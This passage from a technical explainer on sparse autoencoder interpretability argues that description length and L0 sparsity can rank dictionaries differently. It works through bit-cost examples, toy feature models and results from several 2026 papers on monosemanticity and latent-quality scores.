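| 131,072 latents, of which 114,688 are known to be dead | 50 | 486 |
| 16,384 latents, each duplicated | 100 | 975 |

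Making the dictionary eight times wider adds 3 bits per active latent. Under the Babies property, the extra zeros make the code sparser and so improve its score, but here they make it more expensive. Latents known never to fire cost nothing, because the sender and receiver can leave them out of the list. Duplicating every latent doubles the cost, whereas Cloning requires the score to stay the same. (A cleverer scheme could avoid this by naming each pair only once.)

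Description length also depends on how often each latent fires, which no measure computed on one token at a time can detect. If 16,384 latents fire equally often and independently, with a mean L0 of 50, an efficient code uses about 490 bits to identify the active ones. If 500 of the latents account for half of the firing, it uses only about 412 bits, because common latents can have shorter codes.

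Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values to the same reconstruction error of about 0.015, and found that roughly 5 bits per activation were enough. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. An SAE in between gave the shortest descriptions, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimizing L0 alone would have favored the whole digits. The strokes look like the most useful parts, but this is a judgment by eye on a simple dataset.

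*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) later used description length to compare ordinary SAEs with ones that activate directions in groups. On DINOv3, an image model, all three of its grouped designs gave shorter descriptions. Naming a group identifies all its directions at once, an advantage that L0 doesn't reflect. Specifying which 48 of 16,384 directions are active takes about 469 bits if they are chosen separately, but about 115 if they are chosen as 12 groups of four.

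### Where description length and L0 disagree

Ayonrinde and colleagues use two yes-or-no features, A and B, to show when the criteria differ. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, since it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present, but its description length can be higher or lower. In the table, each feature is present on 10% of inputs, and each latent's state is sent separately.

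| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Description length favors the extra latent only when the combination is common enough. This result depends on encoding each latent's state separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations, so encoding all the latents jointly would take the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate encoding by arguing that people need to be able to understand each latent on its own.

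The encoding scheme matters even more for hierarchies. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An SAE can have latents for "bird" and "any other animal", or for "animal" and "bird", with both firing for a bird. The first pair has an L0 of 0.10 and takes 0.573 bits. The second has an L0 of 0.15 and takes 0.755 bits if we send the two latents separately. If we send the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active, the second pair takes 0.569 bits, slightly fewer than the first. Description length therefore discourages the absorption seen in the first pair only if the encoding scheme uses the hierarchy.

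### Comparing at equal reconstruction

Defenders of sparsity scores can reply that researchers don't use them alone. If two SAEs reconstruct equally well, the one with fewer active latents gives a shorter explanation.

Comparing sparsity scores works for two codes from the same dictionary, because the latents have the same meanings in both. It also helps expose duplicates. It is unreliable for different dictionaries. In the toy model with 50 features, the correct dictionary would need more than five active latents to match the wrong one's error of 2.73, so the wrong dictionary would still have the better L0.

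Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that this problem is more general. They call a dictionary monosemantic if each latent matches a single concept. In a simplified model where concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strength, any monosemantic SAE satisfies

$$\text{error} + \text{mean L0} = \text{average number of concepts present}.$$

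With 11 concepts present on average, a monosemantic SAE needs an L0 of 8 to reach an error of 3. An SAE that uses one latent for two concepts that often occur together can reach the same error with a lower L0. If the best SAE at some L0 mixes concepts, any monosemantic SAE that reconstructs at least as well must have a higher L0. In experiments with 20 synthetic concepts, requiring purer latents raised either L0 or the error.

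Mencattini and colleagues argue that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. The two-feature calculation above supports this, since the rotation lowers the error even for independent features. But in the five-feature experiment, the four mutually uncorrelated features often fired together without mixing. Correlation may therefore matter more in trained SAEs than the simplified model suggests.

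Description length does not fully solve the problem either. It penalizes unnecessary width, but the wrong and correct dictionaries in the toy model both have 50 latents. Using fewer of them at the same error also saves bits, unless the activations need greater precision, so description length can still favor a latent that combines two concepts.

Choosing the right dictionary therefore requires a direct measure of latent quality, and the available ones are doubtful. Mencattini and colleagues tested Karvonen and colleagues' quality scores on pairs of SAEs in which one had both lower L0 and lower error. They expected the SAE with the lower values to have more mixed latents. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the score based on a language model's explanations of the latents ranked 89% of pairs contrary to this expectation. Sparse probing did best, with 35% of pairs ranked contrary to it, compared with the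 50% that guessing would give.

These failure rates may overstate the problem with the scores. The theorem behind the test applies only to the best SAE achievable within given limits on L0 and error. *Sparse but Wrong* found that an SAE with too high an L0 can also mix features, so even a perfect measure of mixing could fail the test on some pairs.
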